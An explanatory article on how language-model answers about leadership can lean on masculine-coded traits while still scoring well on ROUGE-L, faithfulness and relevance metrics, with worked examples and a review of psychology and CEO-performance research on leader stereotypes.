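# Gender bias in language model answers that score well: masculine-coded traits in leadership advice and what evaluation metrics miss

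## Gender-coded traits and the scores given to answers

People ask large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for advice on work and management, and researchers grade the answers with automatic scores. Most of these scores measure whether an answer resembles a human-written text, keeps to its source documents, or addresses the question. An answer about good leadership can score well on all three and still name only traits that people associate with men.

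*Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* (Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from Amazon, is mainly about how AI systems handle opinions. It includes an invented answer, with masculine-coded traits, to a question about startup chief executives. Agrawal and colleagues write that such an answer "could score excellently" on three common metrics: ROUGE-L, context relevance and faithfulness. Whether they are right depends on how each metric works and on what makes a trait "masculine".

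### Agentic and communal traits

Psychologists who study gender stereotypes classify many traits as agentic or communal. People associate agentic traits, which involve assertion and achievement, more with men, and communal traits, which involve warmth and concern for others, more with women. *Masculine Defaults* (Cheryan and Markus, 2020) lists such stereotypes for the United States, compiled from earlier research. The masculine traits include assertive, competitive, confident, decisive and self-reliant, and the feminine traits include nurturing, agreeable, collaborative, modest, warm and patient. Empathetic and supportive are also communal traits.

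Cheryan and Markus also class analytical and brilliant as masculine, and one of their pairs is leader and follower, with leader as the masculine word. In the American stereotype, then, a question about leadership concerns a masculine role even if it mentions no traits.

"Masculine-coded" and "feminine-coded" mean that people in a given culture associate a trait with men or with women, whether or not the sexes differ in the trait itself. Cheryan and Markus stress that men and women overlap a great deal on many traits, and that people differ more within each gender than between genders. Sometimes the choice of measure produces the gap. Researchers often measure risk-taking by reckless driving or drug use, which are stereotypically male, but when the risk is a bet on the outcome of a dating show, women score as high as men.

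The traits coded as masculine or feminine also vary from place to place. In Korea, for example, the male role is the more communal one. Much of the American research drew on middle- and upper-class White people, so a word list based on it may give inaccurate results for a text meant for other readers.

Language models reproduce at least part of the pattern. *Gendered by Design*, a University of Edinburgh article by the doctoral student Jacqueline Rowe, describes a test of 24 models in 30 languages. The models associated leadership and toughness with masculine gender and empathy with feminine gender.

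### How the scores work

Many systems give the model information beyond its training. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system finds documents relevant to the question, and the model answers from them. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the usual steps in *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*. In advance, the system cuts its documents into chunks and turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too, fetches the chunks that match it best and, most often, adds them to the prompt. A leadership-coaching system of this kind might draw on a company's training manuals. Evaluators can grade both the documents the system found and the answer the model wrote.

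The older scores compare the answer with a reference answer, usually a text that a person has written. ROUGE-L is one of these overlap metrics. It rests on the longest common subsequence, meaning the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, whether or not other words stand in between. If that series is L words long, then:

- precision = L / number of words in the answer
- recall = L / number of words in the reference answer
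- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference is "a good leader listens to the team and then decides" (ten words) and the answer is "a good leader decides quickly" (five words), their longest common subsequence is the four words "a good leader decides". Precision is therefore 4/5, recall is 4/10 and F1 is about 0.53. The answer "a good leader listens closely" gets the same F1, because the formula doesn't distinguish a match on the agentic word "decides" from a match on the communal word "listens".

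Recall falls when an answer leaves out part of the reference, but it also falls when the answer puts the same idea in other words, so low recall does not necessarily mean that a trait is missing. If the reference had mentioned only decisiveness, an answer that did the same would not have lost recall for leaving out other traits.

Faithfulness has a different basis. It is the share of an answer's claims that the supplied documents support:

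- faithfulness = supported claims / all claims in the answer

*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to compute faithfulness that researchers still use. A language model breaks the answer into short claims and judges whether the retrieved text supports each one. The score is the fraction of claims that are supported, so an answer with nine supported claims out of ten scores 0.9. Claims that the answer leaves out don't affect the score. If the retrieved documents discuss decisiveness and empathy at equal length, an answer that draws only on the passages about decisiveness can still score a perfect 1.

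Relevance is how well an answer, or a retrieved document, addresses the question. For answers, Es and colleagues chose a roundabout method. A language model reads the answer and writes several questions that the answer might be a reply to. Software then turns these questions and the original one into vectors and measures how close they are:

- answer relevance = average similarity between the original question and the generated questions

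Es and colleagues meant this score to penalise incomplete answers, but a missing trait lowers it only if the omission changes the questions that the model generates from the answer. Given a list of only agentic traits, a model would most likely still generate a question close to "what makes a good leader?", and the score would stay high.

One definition of context relevance for retrieved documents is the share of their sentences that a model picks out as useful for answering the question. A passage on assertiveness is useful for a question about leadership whether or not a passage on empathy is also retrieved.

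The scores work more or less well for their intended purpose, which does not include measuring balance between kinds of traits. Es and colleagues had people choose the better of two answers, or of two retrieved texts, for questions drawn from 50 Wikipedia pages. The scores matched these choices 95% of the time for faithfulness, 78% for answer relevance and 70% for context relevance.

Only the reference answer gives a person a place to write down what a balanced answer contains, so it matters which scores need one. *Engineering the RAG Stack* (2026), a review of RAG systems, lists the reference requirements for the main answer scores. *ragR* (2026), which presents an evaluation package for the programming language R, adds the requirement for context recall, a score for the retrieved documents.

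| Score | What it measures | Needs a reference answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Whether the answer is identical to an accepted one, apart from details such as capitals and punctuation | Yes |
| BLEU, ROUGE-L | Words or word sequences in common with the reference | Yes |
| BERTScore | Similarity of meaning to the reference | Yes |
| Context recall | Whether the retrieved text holds enough to support the reference | Yes |
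| Faithfulness | Share of the answer's claims that the retrieved text supports | No |
| Answer relevance | Fit between the answer and the question | No |
| Context relevance | Share of the retrieved text that is useful for the question | No |

Of these, context recall is perhaps the most likely to reveal that the documents favor one kind of trait, provided that the reference mentions both.

### Which scores researchers use

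Overlap metrics are old but still common. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 14,171 papers at four conferences between 2020 and 2025, and analysed the 3,334 that dealt with open-ended text generation. About 95% of these used automatic metrics. ROUGE and BERTScore still dominate work on summarising, BLEU dominates translation, and question answering relies heavily on exact matches. Yang and colleagues attribute part of this to older datasets, which typically supply a single reference answer and so make overlap easy to compute. Ni and colleagues also report frequent use of BLEU and ROUGE to evaluate chatbots.

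The main change is the arrival of LLM judges, language models that score or compare the outputs of language models. Under 1% of the papers used one before 2023, and 46% did in 2025. The share with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43% over the whole period. LLM judges have mostly supplemented the overlap metrics rather than replaced them. After adjusting for year, task and conference, Yang and colleagues found that papers with an LLM judge were 1.28 times as likely as others to report human evaluation too, so the judges have not simply replaced human evaluators.

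Research on RAG has gone further towards judges. Agrawal and colleagues surveyed 36 datasets that researchers use to evaluate such systems, and only six list ROUGE or ROUGE-L among their measures, the newest of them from 2022. Three papers from 2026 give an idea of current practice:

- *Little Brains, Big Feats* (2026), a study of small models, has LLM judges score each answer between 0 and 1 for correctness, relevance and faithfulness.
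- *RH-RAG* (2026), on long documents, has OpenAI's GPT-4o choose between pairs of answers on coherence, relevance and writing quality. Each pair goes through twice with the order swapped, since judges tend to favour one position.
- *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) keeps exact match, but adds faithfulness and answer relevance from a recent version of the Ragas software, with GPT-5.1 as the judge. For some comparisons a judge also sees the reference answer alongside two candidates.

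For an open question about leadership in 2026, ROUGE-L is probably the least important of the three scores Agrawal and colleagues named. Their argument is stronger for faithfulness and relevance, which are in everyday use and involve no reference answer.

An LLM judge could check for gender bias if its instructions mentioned it, but researchers seldom include this criterion. Yang and colleagues sorted the criteria in the papers they reviewed into an existing catalogue of 111 kinds of text quality. The catalogue had no entry for the absence of bias or stereotypes, so they added one. They counted 172 uses of this criterion by human and LLM judges combined. By comparison, human judges alone used relevance to the input as a criterion in 805 papers.

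### Group difference and one-sided emphasis

Gender bias in an answer can mean two separate things, and a test for one can miss the other entirely.

A group difference occurs when changing only the gender of the person concerned in a prompt changes the answer. In an example from the University of Edinburgh article, a model approves one loan application and rejects another that is identical except for the applicant's gender. Researchers look for such differences with paired prompts, which match in everything but a gender cue such as a name, a pronoun or the word "female".

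An answer can emphasize only agentic traits without mentioning gender. Suppose a new manager asks how to lead a team, and the model recommends taking charge early and projecting confidence, but not listening to people or supporting them. If the model gives this same advice to Anna and to Peter, a paired-prompt test shows no difference, even though all of the advice is agentic. The answer that Agrawal and colleagues invented is another example, since the question it responds to doesn't mention anyone's gender.

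Conversely, a model might tell men to be decisive and women to be supportive. Trait counts across the pooled answers would then look fairly balanced, even though comparing answers to paired prompts would show a large gap.

Cheryan and Markus made much the same distinction for workplaces. In differential treatment, people treat or judge women worse than men. In what they call masculine defaults, a culture rewards masculine-coded behaviour or regards it as normal or necessary. In their example, men in many meetings interrupt women more than they interrupt each other, which is differential treatment. A team could fix that by interrupting the men more. Everyone would then be treated equally, but interrupting would have become the accepted way to talk. That is a masculine default, because women interrupt less than men and are more likely to meet disapproval when they do. Lombard, Azpeitia and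 Cheryan (2021) make the same distinction in writing about political leadership.

Cheryan and Markus compare the pair to disparate treatment and disparate impact in American civil rights law. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule harms one group more than another. The comparison only partly fits language models. A masculine default, as they define it, puts more women than men at a disadvantage, but one-sided emphasis is only a feature of the text, and showing that such a text harms anyone requires separate evidence.

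Teleki, Dong and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models in *Masculine Defaults via Gendered Discourse in Podcasts and Large Language Models*. They found that an OpenAI model that turns words into vectors represents words typical of men's talk more stably than words typical of women's. They call this a masculine default because systems that use the vectors may work better for men. The finding concerns how a model processes speech, though, and reveals little about what a model would advise a manager to do.

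The obvious way to test advice is to count the gender-coded traits in it. *Transcending the "Male Code"* (2023) applied word counts of this kind to text datasets, at a time when research on language technology had hardly looked at gendered word choice. Counting requires someone to decide what the numbers should be, for example when an answer has eight agentic traits and one communal trait. Paired prompts mostly avoid this problem because they differ only in a gender cue, so the natural standard is that the answers should not differ. Cheryan and Markus favour a balance in which neither set of traits has priority, but a reader who believes that startups reward assertiveness could call the eight-to-one answer accurate. Settling that disagreement would require evidence about leaders as well as texts.

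## A constructed answer about startup CEOs and its scores

Agrawal and colleagues use the example of a user asking a RAG system, "What leadership qualities are most important for startup CEOs?" They wrote a three-sentence answer that recommends analytical thinking, decisive action under pressure, assertiveness, composure in negotiations, confidence in front of investors, "aggressive persistence", calculated risks, conviction and competitive drive. Cheryan and Markus class at least five of these nine qualities (analytical, decisive, assertive, confident and competitive) as masculine in the American stereotype. The answer includes no communal qualities, such as listening to staff, supporting them or including them in decisions.

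Agrawal and colleagues did not score this invented answer. In the body of the paper they write that such an answer "could" score excellently, but in the appendix they describe it as "scoring excellently across standard metrics", which they did not test. Readers cannot compute the scores either, because the example includes no reference answer or retrieved documents. Context relevance grades the documents, so the answer would not affect it.

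The same paper also prints a real, fairly balanced chatbot answer to a question of opinion. In January 2026, ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, described small business owners' views on tax policy, including both what they like and what they complain about. Agrawal and colleagues object only that a user cannot tell whether the balance came from the sources or from the model's tendency to sound even-handed. The startup answer is therefore evidence about what the scores would miss, while separate research examines what models actually write about leaders.

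Agrawal and colleagues include the example in a paper on opinions because they distinguish between factual questions and matters of opinion. "What is the corporate tax rate in the United States?" has one correct answer, and more documents should reduce a system's uncertainty about it. When the question is what business owners think of tax policy, more documents should give a fuller picture of their disagreement. The paper argues that RAG systems, and the tests for them, treat both as questions with one correct answer. It classes the startup question as a matter of opinion, where an answer that leaves out collaborative and inclusive views of leadership misrepresents what people think. Someone who believes that research can establish which traits make founders succeed would consider it closer to a factual question.

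### The arithmetic of ROUGE-L

ROUGE-L is simple enough to check by hand. Suppose a person has written this reference answer: "Good leaders are decisive, confident, warm and patient." It has eight words and names two agentic traits and two communal ones. The table gives the scores of six possible answers, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

| Answer | Traits | Longest common subsequence | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
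| Good leaders are decisive, confident, bold and tough | Agentic only | 6 words | 0.75 |
| Good leaders are kind, humble, warm and patient | Communal only | 6 words | 0.75 |
| Good leaders are firm, assured, warm and patient | Both | 6 words | 0.75 |
| Good leaders are patient, warm, confident and decisive | Both | 5 words | 0.63 |
| Good leaders are tall, rich, loud and lucky | Neither | 4 words | 0.50 |
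| People follow those who choose firmly, trust themselves, care and wait | Both | 1 word | 0.11 |

The agentic-only answer shares the words "good leaders are decisive confident and" with the reference, in that order. That makes six words out of eight in each text:

- precision = 6/8 = 0.75
- recall = 6/8 = 0.75
- F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.75) = 0.75

The communal-only answer also shares six words with the reference, "good leaders are warm and patient", and gets the same score. ROUGE-L falls by the same amount whichever half of the traits is missing.

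The answer that replaces "decisive" and "confident" with the close synonyms "firm" and "assured" covers all four ideas, but it also scores 0.75.

The answer with the same four traits in reverse order scores lower than either one-sided answer. After "good leaders are", only two more words can match, for example "warm and", because word order counts. The full paraphrase in the last row scores lowest. Choosing firmly, trusting oneself, caring and waiting correspond to the four traits in the reference, but the only shared word is "and". Precision is 1/11, recall is 1/8, and F1 is about 0.11. The nonsense answer about tall, rich and lucky leaders scores more than four times as high because it contains "good", "leaders", "are" and "and" in the same order as the reference.

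All of these scores depend on the reference. If the person had written the agentic-only sentence as the reference, that sentence would score 1.0, the balanced one 0.75 and the communal-only one 0.50. A model would score higher for sharing the reference writer's slant, whatever it was.

Adding more references does not necessarily fix this, because some benchmarks compare an answer with several references and keep only the best match. If the balanced and agentic-only sentences were both references, the agentic-only answer would score 1.0, the same as the balanced one, and the communal-only answer would score 0.75.

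### Overlap scores on longer and newer answers

Real answers are longer than these sentences and seldom open with the same words, so we also need to look at how overlap scores behave in practice. Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE in 2004 to grade summaries. Overlap is a more reasonable guide there than it is for open questions, because people and machines that summarise the same article draw on the same words. *The Illusion of a Perfect Metric*, a 2025 review by Oliva, Correia and colleagues, lists how each evaluation metric was first validated. ROUGE was originally tested on summaries from the Document Understanding Conferences of 2001 to 2003, and the test compared whole systems. Such a test establishes whether the systems that people prefer on average also get higher average scores, but a metric can pass it and still be a poor guide to any single answer.

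Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) ran the best-known test of ROUGE-L on open questions in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*. They compared their own retrieval system with earlier ones and with some deliberately silly baselines on ELI5, a collection of questions and paragraph-length answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The scores below are on a scale of 0 to 100.

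| Text scored | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| An early RAG system | 16.1 |
| A random answer to some other question | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR, another system with retrieval | 18.5 |
| The question itself, copied five times | 20.0 |
| The longest human answer, against the other human answers | 21.2 |
| The system that Krishna and colleagues built | 24.4 |
| The two human answers that match each other best | 26.2 |

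Copying out the question scored higher than both earlier retrieval systems. On a second set of questions, it beat the early RAG system by 16.9 to 14.1 but scored just below BART + DPR. The human answers scored lower than the new system's, but volunteers who saw the two side by side preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%.

Krishna and colleagues mention one reason human answers overlap so little. People on Reddit can read the answers already posted and may want to offer a different perspective. If the first answer to a leadership question left out empathy, a second writer who noticed would write about it, and the two answers would match poorly.

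These figures also weaken the claim that the startup answer would score "excellently" on ROUGE-L. If the best-matching pairs of human answers reach only 26 out of 100, hardly any paragraph about startup CEOs will score that well, whether it is one-sided or not. A more defensible claim is that a one-sided answer won't necessarily score lower than a balanced one. That is still a problem for anyone who uses the metric to choose between systems, since a few points often decide which system ranks higher.

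In another experiment, Krishna and colleagues replaced the documents their system had retrieved with random ones. ROUGE-L barely changed, from 24.4 to 24.2, and volunteers only slightly preferred the answers written with the retrieved documents. A good overlap score is therefore weak evidence that the system used its sources, and evaluators have to measure faithfulness separately.

ELI5 and the systems in that study are old, but newer work finds similar trouble with paraphrase. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a paper on detecting factual errors, had three people judge each of 200 short answers by a small Mistral model. It also marked an answer as wrong whenever the ROUGE-L score was below 0.3, a common rule in that field. The rule caught 96% of the answers that people judged wrong, but people judged only 40% of the answers it marked as wrong to be wrong. On a measure of overall agreement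 with the human verdicts, ROUGE-L scored 0.142 and an LLM judge 0.723. The sample was chosen to include many cases in which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary answers.

Other recent studies are kinder to overlap metrics:

- *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German, compares scores with the average grade from people who marked 45 solutions blind. ROUGE had a correlation of 0.68 with the grades, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A metric based on sentence vectors managed only 0.32.
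- *CUS-QA* (2025), a set of questions that require local knowledge, reports correlations above 0.85 between overlap metrics, including ROUGE-L, and human judgments of correctness, as long as the questions are in text and the comparison is between whole systems.
- *BLEUBERI* (2025) finds that BLEU comes surprisingly close to purpose-built reward models in predicting which of two answers people prefer. Its agreement with people improves when there are more references, especially references by stronger models.

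Each of these results is hard to extend to leadership advice. The people who marked the legal solutions used the same reference solution as the metric, so some agreement was expected, as noted in the legal study. Legal answers also have to use particular terms. *CUS-QA* suggests that overlap works well on its questions because the answers contain many names, and a name is either there or not. Leadership advice such as "Be decisive but listen to people" can be worded in many ways.

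Overlap metrics match human ratings less well when answers can be worded more freely. *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) reports only weak correlations between these metrics and human ratings of conversation, some of them in the wrong direction. In *BALSAM* (2025), a benchmark of Arabic models, the correlations for ROUGE and BLEU varied widely between types of task and were low on average. A model that gave terse answers also had an advantage on the BALSAM metrics, whereas longer answers scored higher on ELI5. Length evidently affects scores, but whether shorter or longer answers score higher depends on the reference answers.

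Oliva and colleagues conclude from their review that no single metric is good enough for general use. They report that overlap metrics are better at spotting bad systems than at separating middling ones from good ones. An answer like the one about startup CEOs is fluent and on topic, so it falls in the range where these metrics are weakest. How well a metric correlates with human ratings also depends on the reference text. In one study of news summaries that they discuss, ROUGE-L agreed better with human ratings of faithfulness after the researchers replaced the original references with summaries by freelance writers.

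None of the studies above tests for gender bias. Participants judged legal reasoning, correctness, coherence or general preference. If such judges do not mind when an answer leaves out communal traits, a metric's scores could match their judgments perfectly and still fail to detect the omission.

### Faithfulness and relevance when the sources lean one way

The claim about faithfulness holds up better, because it follows almost directly from the definition. If each trait in three sentences from the ROUGE-L example counts as one claim, such as "good leaders are decisive" or "good leaders are warm", each sentence contains four claims. Faithfulness depends on which of them the retrieved documents support.

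| The documents support | Agentic-only answer | Balanced answer | Communal-only answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the agentic traits | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Only the communal traits | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Both kinds of trait | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If every document praises decisiveness and toughness, the agentic-only answer is perfectly faithful and the balanced answer loses half its score. A developer who tuned the system for faithfulness would then push it away from balanced answers. The balanced answer does not score highest in any of the three cases.

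*ragR* states the same rule explicitly in its instructions to the people who checked its scores. They had to judge whether the supplied text supported a claim, without considering whether the claim was true in general. The invented startup answer includes the claim that "research shows that effective leaders" have certain qualities. That claim would probably pass if the supplied text included an investor's article making the same assertion, even if no such research exists.

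Es and colleagues had good reason to make faithfulness this strict. They designed it to catch claims that a model has made up, and they give law as an example of a field where an answer must agree with its sources. A company that builds a coaching system on its own training manuals may well want to know when the system adds advice that the manuals lack, even if the advice is sensible. In that case the balanced answer's low score is correct, and the problem is the choice of documents.

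Answer relevance is supposed to fall when an answer is incomplete, but the way Es and colleagues tested it suggests that it may not detect the omission in the startup answer. They used questions about events described on Wikipedia. To obtain less relevant answers, they instructed ChatGPT to answer each question "in an incomplete manner", then checked whether the score favoured the fuller answer, as their human annotators did. An answer that omits half the facts about an event may well look like an answer to a narrower question. The startup answer looks complete, so a model would probably still guess a question close to the original.

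The guessed question could occasionally reveal the omission. If the model produced "Why do startup CEOs need to be aggressive?" instead, the similarity to the original question would drop, and so would the score. But the score could also drop for an answer that dwelt on empathy or spent too long on fundraising, so, as with ROUGE-L, a reader could not tell the cause from the score.

Breadth does not raise the context relevance score. Ten useful sentences on assertiveness score 10/10, and adding five on empathy gives 15/15, which is the same score. Es and colleagues wanted the metric to discourage padding, because long inputs cost more and models tend to miss material in the middle of them. A wider selection of documents therefore gains nothing and may lower the score, since any sentence the judging model labels unnecessary counts against it.

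A related score, context precision, depends partly on where the useful chunks of text appear in the search results. The annotators for ragR had to mark a chunk as useful even if it supported only one part of a multi-part reference answer. So a chunk about decisiveness counts in full, and a system can fill its results with such chunks without lowering its score.

### What the scores can fairly be blamed for

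Agrawal and colleagues write that traditional metrics "cannot detect what was excluded", which is true of faithfulness and context relevance but too strong for scores that use a reference. In the first example, omitting "warm" and "patient" lowered the agentic-only answer's recall from 1.0 to 0.75, although replacing those words with synonyms would have lowered it by the same amount.

Context recall does better because it gives a separate verdict on each statement in the reference. If the reference names all four traits and the documents support only the two agentic ones, context recall is 2/4, or 0.5. A person can then see from the verdicts that the statements about warmth and patience are unsupported. However, the ragR annotators had no instruction to consider whether a reference statement was the best possible answer, so a one-sided reference would go unflagged.

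Much of the trouble comes from how researchers use the scores. Yang and colleagues checked whether a random sample of 50 papers that used automatic metrics explained what each metric was meant to measure. Two annotators found an explanation for between 21% and 36% of the metrics, and only 6% of the papers gave one for every metric. When a paper reports a ROUGE or BLEU score simply as a sign of quality, readers may assume that it covers more than shared words. Yang and colleagues recommend a checklist that would prevent this by having researchers name the property each metric stands for and not rely on word overlap for claims about meaning.

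Ehud Reiter, who has worked on text generation since 1990, goes further in *NLG Evaluation* (2026). He argues that comparison with human-written references no longer works well, because language models sometimes write as well as people or better. A difference from the reference is therefore no longer a sign of error. If the reference on startup CEOs were one-sided, for example, a model would lose marks for giving a more balanced answer.

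Reiter reports that evaluators now pay more attention to accuracy, omissions and whether a text suits its context, and that more of them have knowledgeable people mark specific problems in a text instead of rating it overall. An annotator looking for omissions could flag the startup answer, but somebody would first have to decide that empathy belongs in a good answer. Leadership advice has no equivalent of the patient records that help determine what a medical report must include.

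### The survey of 36 datasets

A better metric would still need suitable questions. The 36 datasets that Agrawal and colleagues surveyed date from 2013 to 2025. By their count, only one dataset tests whether a system can combine differing opinions into an answer, and two more do so in part.

| Dataset | Year | What it tests | Tests opinions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpinioRAG | 2025 | Summaries of opinions in online reviews | Yes |
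| BERDS | 2025 | Whether a search finds documents for each perspective | In part |
| PIR | 2024 | Whether a search finds documents for a given perspective | In part |

In their full list, they also mark TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, as partly about opinion, but don't include it in the count in the text. The other 32 consist mostly of questions with a correct answer: trivia, reading comprehension, questions that combine facts from several documents, school science, medical queries and fact-checking. Typical measures are exact match, accuracy and F1. The list includes ELI5, the Reddit collection on which copied questions scored so well, which is scored with ROUGE-L.

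The count usefully describes what the field tests, but it is less damning than it may sound. Nobody would expect school science questions to measure how well a system handles differing opinions. The count also covers only major datasets, and smaller ones may do more. The complaint applies mainly to developers who rely on such tests and then use the system for advice, reviews or discussion forums.

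None of the 36 has gender or stereotypes as its stated focus. Three deal with opinions or perspectives, but a good result on them would not rule out gender bias, since a system could summarise hotel reviews fairly and still give one-sided advice about leadership. BERDS and PIR are more relevant because "leaders should be assertive" and "leaders should be supportive" could count as two perspectives on one question, but somebody would have to write that question and label the documents accordingly.

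The standard that Agrawal and colleagues propose for opinions would not guarantee balance either. They want a system to represent views in proportion to how common they are, and they built a retrieval system with that aim. They usually have to estimate how common a view is from the documents themselves, which they acknowledge may be a biased sample of what people think. Suppose that eight out of ten articles on startup founders praise aggressive persistence and two praise empathy. A proportional answer would give most of its space to persistence and some to empathy. The invented answer fails this standard because it leaves out the communal traits altogether, but an answer that leaned heavily towards the agentic ones could meet it.

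## Studies of people: leader stereotypes, leader performance and the effect of wording

A leadership answer made up of agentic traits could reflect a stereotype, an accurate account of what helps leaders succeed, or some of both. Psychologists have measured how masculine people's usual picture of a leader is, and economists have compared chief executives' traits with their companies' results. A few experiments have tested whether slanted text changes what people write or want.

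### How masculine the picture of a leader is

In 1973 the psychologist Virginia Schein introduced a test that researchers call "think manager, think male". One group of participants rates successful middle managers on a list of traits (Schein's own list has 92), a second group rates men in general on the same list, and a third rates women in general. Each participant rates only one of the three, so they can't easily guess that the study is about gender. The researchers average the ratings for each trait, then correlate the averages for managers first with those for men and then with those for women. The correlation is close to 1 if participants rate managers and men high on the same traits and low on the same traits, and close to 0 if the ratings of women don't help predict the ratings of managers.

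In *Are Leader Stereotypes Masculine?* (2011), Koenig, Eagly and colleagues meta-analyzed 40 studies of this type. They did the same for studies with two other designs, in which participants rate only leaders.

| Design | Studies | What participants do | Pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think manager, think male | 40 | Rate managers, men or women on many traits | Correlation with leaders: 0.62 for men, 0.25 for women |
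| Agency and communion | 22 | Rate a leader on an agentic scale and a communal scale | Agentic rating higher by 1.55 standard deviations |
| Masculinity and femininity | 7 | Place leadership jobs on one scale from feminine to masculine | 0.94 standard deviations to the masculine side of the midpoint |

Psychologists usually consider a difference of 0.8 standard deviations large. The figure of 1.55 is probably somewhat too high, since the smaller studies tended to report bigger gaps. When Koenig and colleagues corrected for this, the figure fell to 1.15.

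The designs make up for some of each other's weaknesses. Schein's correlations show that people see leaders as similar to men, but not which traits produce the similarity. The separate agentic and communal scales show which traits are involved. The single scale is the crudest, because raters cannot score a job as both masculine and feminine, but researchers have used it on many specific jobs, from boat captain to university president.

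The leader stereotype varies with the job and the rater. Participants rated head librarians as feminine and, in one American study, human resources managers as slightly feminine. They rated school and university leaders as more agentic than communal by 0.75 standard deviations, compared with 1.51 for business managers. The correlation between ratings of leaders and ratings of women was 0.37 among female participants and 0.11 among male participants. One Japanese sample described a good manager as more communal than agentic, but Koenig and colleagues left this result out of the average because it was so far from the rest.

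The stereotype also weakened between 1973 and 2010. American students in a 1975 study rated leadership jobs an average of 2.16 standard deviations to the masculine side, compared with 0.89 among students who rated a largely overlapping set of jobs in a 1993 study. In the "think manager, think male" studies, participants came to see leaders as more similar to women but no less similar to men. Koenig and colleagues conclude that people have added qualities such as warmth and sensitivity to their idea of a leader while keeping dominance and strength. If so, the invented startup answer, which has no communal traits, is narrower than the stereotype had become by 2010.

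Part of the reason may be that people see more women in charge. Koenig and colleagues describe a study of villages in West Bengal, where the government required some councils to elect a woman as chief. People in the villages with this requirement came to see women leaders as more effective, associated leadership less with men, and elected more women at the next election.

The masculine stereotype of leaders causes women two problems, according to the role congruity theory that Alice Eagly and Steven Karau published in 2002. People expect women to be communal and leaders to be agentic, so a woman seems a less likely leader before she has done anything. If she then behaves as leaders are expected to, she violates expectations of how women should behave, and people may judge her more harshly than a man who does the same. Advice to be forceful could therefore work less well for a woman even if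 the model gives everyone the same advice. Softer behaviour doesn't easily solve the problem, since it confirms the original doubt about her as a leader. Koenig and colleagues suggest that women keep some elements of a masculine style for that reason.

### Necessities and extras

Vial and Napier (2018), in *Unnecessary Frills*, asked why there were still few women in top leadership positions although people now say they value communal leaders. They suspected that rating traits one at a time hides the trade-offs between them. In their first study, 273 online participants designed an ideal leader by buying traits with 60, then 40, then 20 "leader dollars". One list combined competence traits, such as capable and intelligent, with communal traits, and another combined assertive traits, such as competitive and decisive, with other communal traits.

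With only 20 dollars, people spent 59% on competence and 41% on communal traits. When the choice was between assertiveness and communal traits, they split the money 51% to 49%, and with the largest budget they spent slightly more on communal traits. Vial and Napier read the shift as a sign that agentic traits are necessities in a leader and communal traits are luxuries.

The direction of the shift supports them, but its size is uncertain. They report that agentic traits received practically none of the last 20 dollars, meaning the difference between the 40-dollar and 60-dollar purchases. Their other figures contradict this. People spent more than half of the 60 dollars on competence, which is over 30 dollars, and less than 59% of the 40 dollars, which is under 24, so at least six of the last 20 dollars went to competence. The most likely explanation is that someone subtracted percentages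 instead of dollars.

In the second study, 249 people imagined themselves as either a team's leader or the leader's assistant, and rated how important each trait was for success in that role. On a seven-point scale, participants in the leader role rated competence 1.09 points above communal traits, but assertiveness only 0.29 points above them. Men's and women's ratings did not differ. Participants in the assistant role rated communal traits above assertive ones.

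So the gap depends heavily on whether competence counts as masculine. Psychologists usually treat it as part of agency, but a reader would hardly call an answer about leadership one-sided for including "capable" and "intelligent". The more plainly masculine traits have only a narrow lead in this study. Participants also wanted to avoid unpleasant masculine traits. Given a 20-dollar budget to spend on removing faults, they spent 62% on faults such as being arrogant, controlling or stubborn, and the rest on faults that people associate with women, such as being weak or emotional.

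### Whether an agentic emphasis could be accurate

This evidence does not establish which traits make leaders effective. A stereotype can be partly right, and the results of one well-known study of chief executives favour agentic traits.

*Which CEO Characteristics and Abilities Matter?* (Kaplan, Klebanov and Sorensen, 2012) uses data from ghSMART, a consulting firm that assesses candidates for top jobs. Between 2000 and 2006, its interviewers spent four hours with each of 316 people whom private equity investors were considering as chief executives. The interviewers asked for examples of what each person had done at every stage of life, then graded them on 30 traits. Kaplan and colleagues followed the 224 who got or kept the job.

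Many of the 30 grades rise and fall together, so the researchers used factor analysis, a method that finds such groupings. The main factor was general ability, which includes all the traits. People with the same general ability differed mostly in whether they leaned towards execution or interpersonal skills. Execution covered speed, aggressiveness, persistence, proactivity, hard work and high standards, while interpersonal skills covered respect, openness to criticism, listening, teamwork, integrity and developing people. These two groups correspond fairly well to agentic and communal traits.

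Kaplan and colleagues separately analysed buyout companies, which are usually mature when investors take them over, and young companies funded by venture capital.

| Group of traits | Buyout companies | Venture-backed companies |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | Higher scores went with success | No reliable positive link |
| Execution | Higher scores went with success | No link |
| Interpersonal skills | No reliable link | Higher scores went with failure |

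In buyouts, an increase of one standard deviation in the execution score was associated with a 13 to 36 percentage point higher chance of success, depending on which measure and controls the researchers used.

A model that had learned from this study could reasonably tell the head of a buyout company to concentrate on execution, without mentioning warmth. Critics who called that answer biased would be asking the model to misreport the evidence. Kaplan and colleagues also cite a theory behind the finding, by Bolton, Brunnermeier and Veldkamp, in which a resolute leader adapts less well to new information but makes it easier to coordinate employees. In some organisations, the gain in coordination outweighs the loss in adaptability.

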